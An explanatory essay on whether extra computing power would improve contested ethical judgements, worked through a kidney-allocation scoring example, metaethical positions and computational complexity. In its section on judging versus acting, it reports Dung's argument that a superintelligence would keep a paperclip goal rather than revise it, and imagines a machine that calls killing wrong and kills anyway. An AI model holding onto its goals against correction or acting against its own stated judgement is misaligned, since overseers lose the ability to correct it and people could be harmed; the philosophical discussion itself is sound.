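# Would More Computing Power Make Ethical Judgements More Accurate?

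## What does the claim that more computing power would improve ethical judgement say?

The claim is that more computing power would make ethical judgements more accurate. It concerns contested judgements about what is right or good, on which informed people still disagree, such as who should receive a scarce organ or how much the suffering of animals counts. The reasoning is that a machine could carry out far more operations than a human brain and weigh more considerations at once, so its answers to such questions would be better than any person's.

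The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the idea in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such an intellect, he held, would answer ethical questions more accurately than humans "in so far as they have correct answers" that can be reached by reasoning and weighing evidence. If nothing makes it correct or incorrect to count a pig's pain at half a person's, a machine cannot judge this more accurately than anyone else. More thinking would not help either if there were a correct answer but no argument or evidence bore on it. Bostrom does not argue that contested questions have correct answers that can be reached in this way. He writes "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit" without saying how far it is one.

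He also claims that a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out which policies lead to which results, and which means best serve given aims. This claim about policy is much easier to accept. It takes the aims as given, so doubts about whether ethics has correct answers don't affect it. The ethical claim probably gets some of its appeal from appearing alongside it.

Neither claim is about computing power as such. Bostrom defines superintelligence by its performance, whether it runs on a digital computer or cultured brain tissue, and lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which it excels. If some ethical thinking is better than other ethical thinking, it is close to true by definition that an intellect far wiser than people will think better about ethics. But a bigger computer would not necessarily be such an intellect. Deep Blue, the chess computer, does not meet his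 definition because it was good at only one thing.

### Four things that "more powerful" can mean

Computing power is the number of operations a system can carry out on a problem. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> of these per second would be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed. He also stressed that the science is unsettled. At the time, the Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, roughly 400 times the lower figure, but nobody knew how to make it do everything a brain does.

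A system also needs software and data, so it helps to distinguish operations from information (what the system knows about the case) and method (the procedure it applies to what it knows). These interact because training, as Carlsmith points out, turns operations and data into software that no one would know how to write directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go in training. But the rules of Go determine who won each game. There is no agreed way to score contested ethical judgements, so there is less reason to expect that training will turn operations into a better method for making them.

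*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises a related distinction from a chapter of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. An ethics committee that deliberates ten thousand times faster has improved in speed. It will get through more cases and check more of its arguments, but it may go on making the same mistakes. According to the book, each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so the distinction applies to the direct effects of extra speed.

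Systems can also differ in their starting values, meaning what they treat as important before they begin to reason about a case. Two systems with the same computing power, information and method can reach opposite verdicts because one gives more weight to fairness. When a large system disagrees with a small one about an ethical question, the reason might be a difference in computing power, information, method or starting values.

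### One kidney, two patients

The following example is invented. A hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and has waited 1 year. Patient B would gain 12 years and has waited 7. The hospital scores each of them by a simple rule:

score = years gained + *w* × years waited

Here *w* is the number of years of life gained that count as much as one year of waiting. A scores 20 + *w* and B scores 12 + 7*w*, so the kidney goes to A when *w* is below 4/3 and to B when it is above.

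The 20 and the 12 are empirical premises, claims about how the world is or will be. The number *w* is an evaluative premise, a claim about what matters and how much. Better prediction can correct the empirical premises, and this can change the verdict. Suppose a better survival model shows that A would gain 16 years instead of 20. The threshold drops from 4/3 to 2/3. A doctor who sets *w* at 1 previously favoured A by 21 points to 19. The better forecast corrects her verdict without changing her values, and she now favours B by 19 to 17.

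Prediction can even end a dispute. If A would gain only 11 years, B wins at every *w* from zero upwards, so people who disagree about waiting time would still choose the same patient. But if one doctor sets *w* at 0.5 and another sets it at 2, they agree on the patient only when A's gain is below 15 years or above 24. Between those figures they disagree however exact the forecast is, because survival models don't output *w*.

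A third doctor thinks that both patients have an equal claim and that the hospital should draw lots. No value of *w* captures her view, because she does not think that years gained and years waited should decide the matter. So evaluative premises include the form of the rule as well as the numbers in it.

American transplant policy has much the same structure. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which develops the national rules, has been working on a composite score for kidneys. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2024) defines the score as a sum over attributes, including waiting time and survival after transplant. Each attribute's rating is multiplied by a weight and by a modifier for the donor organ. In early 2025 the score was still in development and had not been proposed as a policy change, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter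 2025* (2025).

Larkin (2022) explains in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* that the ratings are based on clinical data. For the weights, OPTN asked 431 people to compare the attributes two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance), and to give their "personal value judgments". Where data could put two attributes on a common scale, OPTN used the data instead of asking. For instance, blood type and antibody levels both affect how likely a patient is to find a usable kidney, and records show by how much. The weights varied between groups of participants. On the question in the invented example, participants overall preferred the patient with an excellent longevity match to one who had waited 10 to 15 years. About 65% of participants worked at transplant hospitals and 10% were patients, and Larkin warns against reading the exercise as an opinion survey.

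People don't separate the two kinds of premise as cleanly as the formula does. One participant who sided with the long-waiting patient reasoned that such a patient is probably more likely to die if the offer goes to someone else. This is an empirical claim that a good mortality model could confirm or refute. Some apparent disagreement about *w* is therefore disagreement about survival, which better forecasts could reduce.

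Forecasts of this kind do need correcting. The standard measure of years gained is the difference between expected survival with a transplant and without one. Researchers first published it in 1999, when 33% of kidney candidates were 55 or older. By 2021 the share was 55%. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* set out to improve the measure by recalculating it with recent data and newer statistical methods.

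*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to raw computing power. Working with OPTN's kidney committee, Pivo and colleagues developed an algorithm that cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, with the same underlying model. They then reported results from 50,000 policy simulations, which would have taken about 34 years if run one after another at six hours each. This large and useful gain came from a better algorithm, though a machine more than a thousand times faster would have had a similar effect. Pivo and colleagues highlight four policies, each of which strikes a different balance between the objectives. The simulations can show what each policy gives up, but somebody still has to choose one.

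### Terms

A judgement is more accurate the closer it is to whatever would make it correct. The forecast that patient A will gain 20 years is correct if A would live 20 years longer with the kidney than without it. It is much less clear what would make a particular *w* correct, and philosophers give different accounts. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, so they can say that a particular *w* is mistaken even if every doctor in the country accepts it. Constructivism is a family of views on which moral truth depends on what people would accept after some specified process of reasoning. On these views, the right *w* is the one that the process would produce, and a machine that could predict the outcome would have evidence about the right answer.

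Idealisation means imagining a judge with better information, reasoning or impartiality than any real person has. Bostrom uses it when he suggests asking a superintelligence how people would have evaluated some outcomes if they had been more intelligent, had more memory and deliberated for a very long time. Convergence means that reasoners who started from different moral views arrive at the same one, as when the doctors at 0.5 and at 2 both end up at 1. It differs from accuracy, since the view they both reach might be mistaken.

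Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches after adjusting her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit each other. For example, the doctor who sets *w* at 2 has a rule that ranks a patient who would gain 1 year and has waited 10 (21 points) above one who would gain 20 years and has just joined the list (20 points). If she finds that absurd, she can lower *w*, change the rule, or decide that her reaction was wrong. She is in equilibrium when no such clashes remain.

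In computer science, a problem is intractable when the number of steps needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic machine can solve larger cases. For example, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to divide *n* patients into those who get treatment and those who do not, so each additional patient doubles the work of checking them all. A cleverer method can often avoid this growth, but no such method exists for an intractable problem, so faster hardware adds only a few patients to the largest case anyone can solve.

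### Judging well and acting well

A system might make accurate ethical judgements and still behave badly. Bostrom distinguished judgement from behaviour. Right after the passage on moral thinking, he writes that the choice of a superintelligence's top-level goal is of the utmost importance. The philosopher Leonard Dung defends the distinction more fully in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The standard example is a superintelligence that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips.

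Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same and see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Dung grants that it would have this ability but replies that it would lack a motive to change its goal. If its only goal is to make paperclips, giving up that goal would mean fewer paperclips, which gives it a reason to keep the goal. Dung's plain-language summary uses the example of a football player whose goal is for his team to win. Changing that goal would hurt his team's chances, since he might then join the other side.

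Olle Häggström's objection draws on metaethics. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Then a superintelligence would be motivated to act well. Dung answers that the last premise is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine states that killing is wrong and then kills, a philosopher who holds the premise will conclude that the machine was not really making a moral judgement. That does not make the killing any less possible, and the machine's statement could still be correct and useful to whoever asked for it.

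The reply works less well against Peter Railton, who suggests that a system may have to learn sensitivity to ethical features together with sensitivity to other features of its surroundings, so that it is hard to remove one without damaging the other. This is a hypothesis about how abilities develop, so pointing to what a finished system has reason to do doesn't refute it. Dung himself leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks regardless of what it was rewarded for.

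His argument is compatible with a superintelligence being better than anyone at saying what one ought to do. Such a system could even write excellent ethics papers while turning the world into paperclips. But the argument gives no reason to think that the papers would be right, which depends on what, if anything, makes ethical claims true.

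## What could make an ethical judgement accurate when people dispute it?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. In the kidney example, one doctor sets the weight on waiting time, *w*, at 0.5 and gives the kidney to patient A, while another sets it at 2 and gives it to patient B. The main metaethical positions disagree about what it would mean for a value of *w* to be right. If one of the doctors is mistaken, whether a computer could correct her depends on what makes her mistaken.

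### What each position implies for the kidney

Suppose moral realism is true and the correct value of *w* is 1.1. Both doctors are then wrong about *w*, but the one who uses 0.5 is closer and happens to choose the right patient, because 1.1 is below the threshold of 4/3.

Realists disagree about what kind of fact this would be. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are not the kind that science studies. W. D. Ross compared the moral order to the structure that the axioms of arithmetic express, and G. E. Moore thought that people sometimes grasp moral truths by intuition. A computer can prove theorems of arithmetic because it already has the axioms. For *w*, the nearest thing to axioms would be intuitions about how much waiting matters, and the doctors disagree about those. More computation could draw out what each doctor's intuitions imply, and might reveal that one doctor's intuitions conflict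 with each other, but it offers no obvious way to find out that the value is 1.1.

Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, open to empirical study. Richard Boyd identifies goodness with a cluster of human goods that psychological and social mechanisms keep together. Suppose that health and trust in public institutions belong to the cluster. The right *w* might then be the one that does most to sustain it. Finding that value is a large empirical problem, which includes predicting how many patients would die on the list under each rule and whether people would go on donating organs if long waits counted for little. Computing power would help here as much as it helps with any forecast, so naturalism is the position most favourable to the claim.

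The difficulty is then in identifying goodness with natural facts. Jacob Sparks points out in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that people who explain why an act is right still mean something more by "right" than their explanation mentions. A doctor could accept every forecast about the cluster and still ask whether the rule that sustains it is fair to the patient who has waited seven years. Naturalists often reply that water is H<sub>2</sub>O even though people could talk about water without knowing any chemistry. Goodness may likewise consist in natural facts, but philosophers dispute which ones, and a forecast doesn't settle that.

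Constructivists, who tie the right *w* to a process of reasoning, disagree about the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes two main families. Kantian constructivists hold that the same process binds all rational agents. In Christine Korsgaard's version, a principle must be able to serve as a law for everyone. A hospital policy of lying to patients about their place on the list would fail this test. But a law that sets *w* at 0.5 and one that sets it at 2 both seem to pass. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, accepts that many moral questions need argument beyond such a test.

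T. M. Scanlon's narrower constructivism covers only right and wrong. His test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles behind an act. This test seems to get closer to *w*, because patient A can object to a high value and patient B to a low one. But somebody still has to judge whose objection is reasonable, and Scanlon holds that reasoning about reasons needs substantive judgements as inputs.

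Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street think that moral truth is always relative to somebody's practical point of view. The right *w* for a doctor is the one that follows from her own values together with the facts. She can be badly wrong about it if she has the facts wrong or hasn't noticed what her other commitments imply. A machine that knew her values could work it out better than she could. But it might give 0.7 for one doctor and 1.8 for the other. The kidney would then still go to different patients, and on Street's view both answers could be correct.

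According to simple subjectivism, a doctor who says that *w* should be 2 is reporting that she approves of setting it at 2, so she can be wrong only if she misreads her own attitude. Moore objected that the two doctors would then not be disagreeing, since each could be describing her own attitude truthfully. Relativists often appeal to a community's standards instead. A doctor can then also be wrong about what those standards are or what they imply, and a computer could help her with both. OPTN's survey of 431 people was a modest attempt at something similar. Two communities with different standards would still get different answers.

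Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude rather than a belief. The doctor who says that *w* should be 2 is expressing, for example, a preference for giving waiting time that much weight. The doctors' attitudes still conflict, because the hospital has one kidney and cannot act on both. In A. J. Ayer's early version, neither attitude is true or false, so a computer could not make either one more accurate. Simon Blackburn's later version, quasi-realism, tries to keep ordinary talk of moral truth and error without moral facts behind it. On his account, when the doctor who chose 2 admits that she may be wrong, she means roughly that she might change her view if she were better informed, more imaginative or more consistent. A computer could supply some of those improvements and test whether her view changed.

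In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan argues that this explains many ordinary mistakes but not fundamental ones, which would survive every change that the person herself counts as an improvement. If being wrong just means holding a view that would not survive such changes, she cannot be fundamentally wrong. She can still think other people are, because she judges their settled views by her own standards. Gamester (2021) defends expressivism against the charge that this asymmetry is smug, in part by arguing that ethical questions have no determinate answer when reasonable outlooks differ fundamentally. If so, a machine could improve both doctors' views as far as possible and the doctors might still disagree, with no grounds for calling either one mistaken.

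The last position is error theory, which J. L. Mackie defended. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective values, and that there are no such values. On this view, it is false that *w* ought to be 0.5, 2, or any other number. A perfectly accurate machine would output none of these claims, though it could still calculate for the hospital which rule saves the most years of life.

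| Position | Correct *w* | Error about *w* | What computing power could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | A value that holds whatever anyone thinks and that science cannot measure | Any other value | Faulty inferences from intuitions |
| Naturalist realism | The value that best serves some natural state, such as a cluster of human goods | Any other value | Most errors, given agreement on which natural state matters |
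| Kantian constructivism | A value, or a range, that passes a test binding on all rational agents | A value that fails the test | Mistakes in applying the test |
| Humean constructivism | The value that follows from a person's own values and the facts | A value that does not follow from them | Mistakes about what follows |
| Simple subjectivism | The value that the speaker approves of | A misreading of her own attitude | Very little |
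| Relativism | The value that a community's standards support | A misreading of the standards or of what they imply | Both kinds of misreading |
| Quasi-realism | The value that the speaker endorses and would keep as her view improved | A view that would not survive improvement | Ignorance and inconsistency behind unstable views |
| Error theory | None | Every claim that *w* ought to have a particular value | Nothing about *w* itself |

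### Why realism does not secure the claim

If realism is true, there may be a fact about *w* for a machine to get right. Bostrom's version of the claim also requires that reasoning can find this fact, which realism doesn't guarantee.

Few realists want to say that moral truth is entirely out of reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes Russ Shafer-Landau, who grants that this position is coherent but thinks it has "about zero appeal". Realists can claim more modestly that people can know some moral truths in favourable conditions, and stay agnostic about the very general questions that philosophers argue over. For example, a realist can be sure that torturing people for fun is wrong and have no opinion on whether anyone could discover *w*. But the claim about computing power concerns contested judgements, and the modest position gives the least assurance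 that people can know the truth about those.

In 1987, William Tolhurst gave an argument that disagreement could leave moral beliefs unjustified. For any moral claim a person accepts, it seems possible for someone else to share all her non-moral beliefs, reason equally well and still reject the claim. If only non-moral beliefs and reasoning bear on whether a moral belief is justified, and the same grounds cannot justify two opposite beliefs, then neither person's belief is justified. Tolhurst thought realists' best response was to suppose that people have a special ability to detect moral truth, though he added that they would then need to explain this ability. He did not regard the argument as conclusive, and some philosophers think the same evidence can sometimes support opposite beliefs.

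Even so, the argument is a problem for anyone who hopes that computing power will settle *w*. If two machines have the same information and reason equally well, but one starts from the values of the doctor whose *w* is 0.5 and the other from those of the doctor whose *w* is 2, doubling the speed of both gives neither an advantage over the other. The special ability might give one an advantage, but nobody knows how to build it or whether extra operations would contribute to it.

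Moral theories are also hard to test. The philosopher Catherine Wilson compares them with theories in astronomy, which people trust when they correctly predict what observers will see. A moral theory could pass a similar test by predicting which acts she will condemn, but that would make it a good theory of her judgements, including any that are wrong. She asks how anyone could find out that a theory such as utilitarianism delivers all the moral truths and nothing else without already knowing what those truths are. A larger machine could predict her judgements almost perfectly and still be no more accurate about ethics than she is.

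Some philosophers argue that disagreement shows that people's methods for forming moral beliefs are unreliable. If people who use much the same method reach opposite conclusions, someone whose moral beliefs happen to be true could easily have ended up with false ones. It is hard to say exactly when two people are using the same method, or when someone could "easily" have ended up with false beliefs. But if the argument is right, people need a better method, and more operations with the old one would not provide it.

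### Why anti-realism does not defeat it

If a doctor believes that A would gain 20 years and the true figure is 16, the doctor is wrong about a fact according to every position in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realists and their opponents can agree that conflicting non-moral beliefs often cause moral disputes. So someone who thinks there are no moral facts still has a reason to want better forecasts before deciding what to do.

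Inconsistency also remains, as another invented case shows. A hospital analyses thousands of past decisions and finds that one doctor has in effect set *w* at 2 when both patients were men and at 0.5 when both were women. She was unaware of this and thinks a patient's sex is irrelevant. Street could say that the doctor has misjudged what follows from her own values. A quasi-realist would expect her to give up at least one of the two weights once she learned about the pattern. A computer could find such a pattern in seconds instead of the months it would take by hand.

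The analysis does not determine which weight she should keep, since 2, 0.5 and anything in between would all be consistent. She may be able to choose using her other values. If she can't, a Humean constructivist will say that there is nothing further for the machine to discover, while a non-naturalist realist will say that there is a further fact but won't have an agreed way of finding it. These two should expect much the same help from a powerful computer, even though they disagree about whether moral facts exist. Whether someone is a naturalist makes more difference, because a naturalist can hope to turn the remaining question into an empirical one.

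### The argument from disagreement

Mackie's *argument from relativity*, published in 1977, starts from the way moral codes vary between societies, periods and social classes. He accepted that variation alone proves little, because scientists disagree too. But he thought that scientists disagree because they speculate on inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes vary because people live differently. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this explanation more plausible than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values but most do so badly.

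The kidney doctors might differ because the one at 2 spends her days with patients on dialysis and the other with people who have recovered from a transplant. If their work has taught them different facts, a machine could share those facts between them. But if it has only shaped what each of them cares about, neither has evidence that the other lacks, and more evidence may not lead them to agree.

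Mackie's argument against moral facts has a gap. Even if people approve of monogamy because they live that way, monogamy might also be objectively good. So Mackie has shown at most that disagreement can be explained without moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from showing that the best explanation rules them out. An argument directly against realism needs the further premise that moral truths, if there were any, would command agreement in favourable conditions. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, concludes that some arguments from disagreement clearly fail and that others challenge realism without refuting it.

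Realists reply more directly that conditions have not favoured agreement. People disagree about the death penalty partly because they disagree about its effects. They resist moral views that imply their own behaviour is wrong. Prejudice and lack of imagination also hinder agreement, and David Brink adds that most people have not thought about their moral views systematically enough. Some disputes are only apparent. For example, polygamy might be acceptable in one society but not in another because their circumstances differ. Derek Parfit argued that secular moral reasoning is still young, so it is too early to conclude that it won't converge. Realists also point to slavery, which was once intensely debated and is now much less controversial.

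If this reply is right, disagreement should shrink as people correct their factual errors, set self-interest aside and reflect for longer. It seems a computer could do much of this work. The important question is how much disagreement would remain. Philosophers call a moral disagreement *radical* if it would persist even in ideal conditions.

There is little evidence on whether moral disagreements would persist if people agreed on the facts. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people in the 1950s and found differences in basic moral attitudes between them and white Americans that he did not think differences in factual belief could explain. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich appeal to research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who trace some of the difference in violence between the American South and North to a Southern "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses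 to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violent retaliation helped protect cattle from thieves. Doris and his colleagues tentatively suggest that Northerners and Southerners would still disagree about such responses even if they had all the facts. Critics reply that these people might change their minds if they reflected more systematically.

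This example seems to favour Mackie, because the attitude obviously comes from a way of life and doesn't obviously rest on a factual error. But it doesn't show what people would think after much longer reflection than anyone has tried. Philosophers who have reflected for decades still disagree over utilitarianism, but there is no settled account of what competent reflection requires, so a realist can always say that they haven't done it properly. It is therefore still an open empirical question how many contested judgements rest on mistakes that a machine could remove. Agreement would not prove realism either, since Mackie could sáy that people may come to think alike because they have come to live alike.

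### Questions that may have no single answer

The discussion so far has assumed that if one doctor is right about the kidney, the other is wrong, but some choices may not work like that. In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang asks readers to imagine tasting a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finding neither tastier than the other. If the two were equally tasty, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may find that the pie with cream still isn't tastier than the sorbet. In that case, the original pie was neither tastier than the sorbet, less tasty, nor equally tasty. Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument.

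She concludes that the two desserts are *on a par*. They can be compared, and there is a real difference in how good they taste, but the difference favours neither. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, had already argued that parity is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others, such as Joseph Raz, think that some options cannot be compared.

The dessert example is useful because missing information doesn't explain the difficulty. The person has tasted both and is the authority on what she enjoys. Chang gives a more serious example of the same kind, a choice between severe pain for a week and a medium-grade headache for a year. She then extends the idea to choices between careers or places to live, where people do lack information. This step is less secure, because someone who knew how both careers would turn out might find that one was better. Chang accepts that people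 facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but she claims that removing the ignorance would not always show one option to be better.

A scoring rule like the one for the kidney cannot represent parity, because each score is a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. When *w* is 4/3, both patients score 21<sup>1</sup>/<sub>3</sub>, and one extra month of life for A would decide the matter. A doctor who thinks the patients are on a par would find that absurd. A bigger computer could calculate the scores to more decimal places and pick a winner almost every time. If Chang is right, it would be wrong in every case where the patients are on a par, and a doctor who said that neither had the stronger claim would be more accurate.

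Philosophers dispute whether parity exists. Another argument for it, the Chaining Argument, starts with a pair that is easy to compare and changes one member in small steps until the pair is hard to compare. No single step seems big enough to make comparable things incomparable, so the hard pair must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similar reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The objection does not defeat the Small Improvement Argument, but it suggests that vagueness may make some choices hard.

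Moral terms may be vague in the way that "tall" is. Perhaps the correct *w* is somewhere between 1 and 1.5, and no fact fixes it more exactly. The original case then has no determinate answer, because the threshold of 4/3 falls inside that range. If a better forecast cuts A's gain to 16 years, the threshold drops to 2/3 and B should get the kidney at every value in the range. Better prediction can therefore make an answer determinate even when the values are vague. It can also make an answer indeterminate, if the corrected forecast moves a threshold into the range.

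Chang rejects indeterminacy as an account of hard choices. She argues that if it were indeterminate what to do, it would always be reasonable to decide arbitrarily, which doesn't fit how hard such choices are. She acknowledges that others, including John Broome, disagree. Realists such as Brink have used indeterminacy to explain why some moral disputes never end. Don Loeb and others reply that competent people would probably notice that a question had no determinate answer and stop holding confident views about it. Yet some of the fiercest disputes are between competent people who are very confident. Indeterminacy therefore probably explains only some moral disputes, though people may be worse at noticing it than this reply assumes.

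People dispute which questions these are, and it can be hard to tell a question that has no answer from one that nobody has answered yet. Wilson, for example, feels unable to say whether late second-trimester abortions are permissible. She finds it implausible that every moral question has a uniquely correct answer, but she also thinks that understanding better what it is like to be a frightened pregnant woman, or a foetus, might eventually make the answer to this one clear.

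### Substitutes for the correct answer

Nobody can look up the correct *w*, so anyone measuring the accuracy of a machine's ethical judgements has to compare them with something else. The easiest comparison is with what most people think. But in many societies, most of those whose opinion counted thought that women should be kept out of the professions, and a machine that agreed with them would have scored well. Sparks mentions that people in the past collectively preferred to put others in subservient roles because of their race or gender, and argues that people today collectively prefer to treat animals horribly. He adds that a machine trained to predict human moral judgements would copy the judgements of imperfect people at a particular time and place. A relativist could answer that excluding women was right by the standards of those societies. For her, agreement with a community's standards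 is close to accuracy itself, so anyone who uses majority opinion as the measure has already taken a side in metaethics.

Measuring accuracy by agreement with experts avoids some of the prejudices of the majority, but experts have their own. Aristotle was as expert in ethics as anyone in fourth-century Athens, yet he argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, in reply to others who thought slavery was contrary to nature. If he had graded the machines, one that defended slavery would have scored higher than one that condemned it. Relying on modern experts raises a different problem, because utilitarians and Kantians contradict each other about what makes acts right. They cannot all be correct, and a machine's score would depend on who was on the panel.

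Later generations can correct some of these mistakes. Wilson lists slavery, routine torture and the exclusion of women from the professions among practices that she now knows to be wrong, and she attributes moral progress to wider factual knowledge and wider concern for others. But later views are not always better. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state forcibly sterilise inmates of its institutions whom it classed as "feeble-minded". The judges' decision would have vindicated someone who had recommended such a law in 1880, but most people now would condemn that person. How accurate a judgement seems therefore depends on when people assess it, and people today have no guarantee that their own assessment is right.

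The remaining substitute is a person's own considered view, which is what she would think after correcting her facts and making her values consistent. This standard would have exposed the mistake of the doctor who treated men and women differently. But it gives a terrible result for Street's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, a Roman emperor who values making people suffer as much as possible. His facts are right and his values are consistent, so his judgement that he should torture people for fun would count as accurate. Street accepts that such a person would have reason to do it. James Lenman, who is also a Humean constructivist about moral reasons, does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that deliberating with others has to rule out torture for fun. A machine that only made Caligula's reasoning faster and more consistent would make him better at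 causing suffering, and by the standard of his own considered view, it would also improve his ethics.

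## Which ethical problems become solvable with more computing power?

A transplant service that has agreed on its values, including how much a year of waiting should count, still has to work out which policies serve them best. A faster computer seems most likely to help with this part, and how much it helps depends on how quickly the amount of computation grows with the number of options.

### The salad bar

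The philosopher Jakob Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) uses a salad bar to show how fast the work can grow. A customer knows how good each of 30 ingredients tastes and wants the best possible salad. One method is to take every ingredient that tastes good. This requires only one check per ingredient, but it may combine sun-dried tomatoes with pineapple, which are delicious separately and disgusting together. To be certain of the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination. Each ingredient is either in or out, so there are 2<sup>30</sup> − 1 combinations, or 1,073,741,823, excluding the empty bowl. At one per second, this would take about 34 years.

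The work in the quick method grows in proportion to *n*, the number of ingredients. This is a case of polynomial growth, in which the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>, apart from a constant factor. The work in the thorough method grows exponentially, because each extra ingredient doubles it. Someone who could imagine a billion salads per second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years, which is the figure for one salad per second.)

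Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. This is only a rough guide to what is practical, as Stenseke acknowledges. A polynomial method that takes *n*<sup>100</sup> steps is too slow to be practical, but an exponential method can be fast enough for a small problem, such as a bar with five ingredients.

NP-hardness is evidence that a problem is intractable. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. Checking a selection is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method, though nobody has proved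 it.

Undecidable problems are worse, because no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs or however much computing power it has. One example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

### A machine a million times faster

Choosing policies can pose the same problem as choosing ingredients at the salad bar. Suppose the transplant service is considering 30 changes to its rules and can adopt or reject each one. The changes interact. For instance, sending kidneys to more distant hospitals helps patients who are hard to match, but kidneys deteriorate in transit, so this change may do harm unless the service also makes offers faster.

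Pivo and colleagues' algorithm takes 15 seconds per simulation. At that speed, trying all 2<sup>30</sup> packages would take about 510 years. A machine a million times faster would finish in four and a half hours. But if the service considered 50 changes instead of 30, the faster machine would need about 535 years.

Each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible packages, so a machine *k* times faster can handle log<sub>2</sub> *k* more choices. A millionfold increase in speed adds about 20 choices, and a billionfold increase adds about 30. The gain is smaller still if the order in which the service introduces the changes matters, because ten changes form 1,023 packages but 9,864,100 ordered plans.

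The table shows the gain for a computer that can only just handle 30 items in the time available.

| Steps needed for *n* items | Largest problem now | Largest problem at a million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 30 | 30,000,000 |
| *n*<sup>2</sup> | 30 | 30,000 |
| *n*<sup>3</sup> | 30 | 3,000 |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 30 | about 50 |
| *n*! (every ordering) | 30 | 33 |

Knowing something about the problem can help more than a faster computer. Suppose the service learns that its changes interact only in pairs, so that no third change affects how two others combine. It can then measure every effect by simulating current policy, each change by itself and each pair. For 30 changes, that is 466 simulations, which take less than two hours, whereas simulating every package would take 510 years. An ordinary laptop can then predict the results of all billion packages in minutes by adding up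 the measured effects. Finding the best package is still NP-hard in general, so the difficulty returns with a few dozen more changes.

### Consequences

Stenseke examines how hard it would be for a computer to follow each of the main approaches in ethics. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. If a computer already knows the value of every outcome, it can find the best of *n* single actions with *n* look-ups. Finding the best plan made up of several actions takes exponential time, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of actions.

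A real machine would also have to work out the outcomes. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. A simple one might link the distance a kidney travels to its time in transit, then to the damage it suffers, and then to the years it lasts. In a chain like this, each variable depends only on the one before, and the number of steps grows as *nv*<sup>2</sup> for *n* variables with *v* possible values each. A chain of 20 variables with 10 values each takes about 2,000 steps, even though the values can combine in 10<sup>20</sup> ways.

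When the arrows are tangled, calculating an exact probability is NP-hard, and so is approximating it within a guaranteed margin of error. Researchers have found restrictions that make the calculation manageable, such as excluding probabilities very close to zero. Stenseke worries that real situations may not meet these restrictions. Rare disasters, for example, have probabilities very close to zero but can matter a great deal to an ethical decision.

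Many decisions also come in sequence, with incomplete information. A doctor chooses a drug for a transplant patient, sees how the patient responds and chooses again, without knowing the exact state of the kidney. When the number of decisions is limited, finding the best strategy is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder. When the decisions continue indefinitely, the problem is undecidable.

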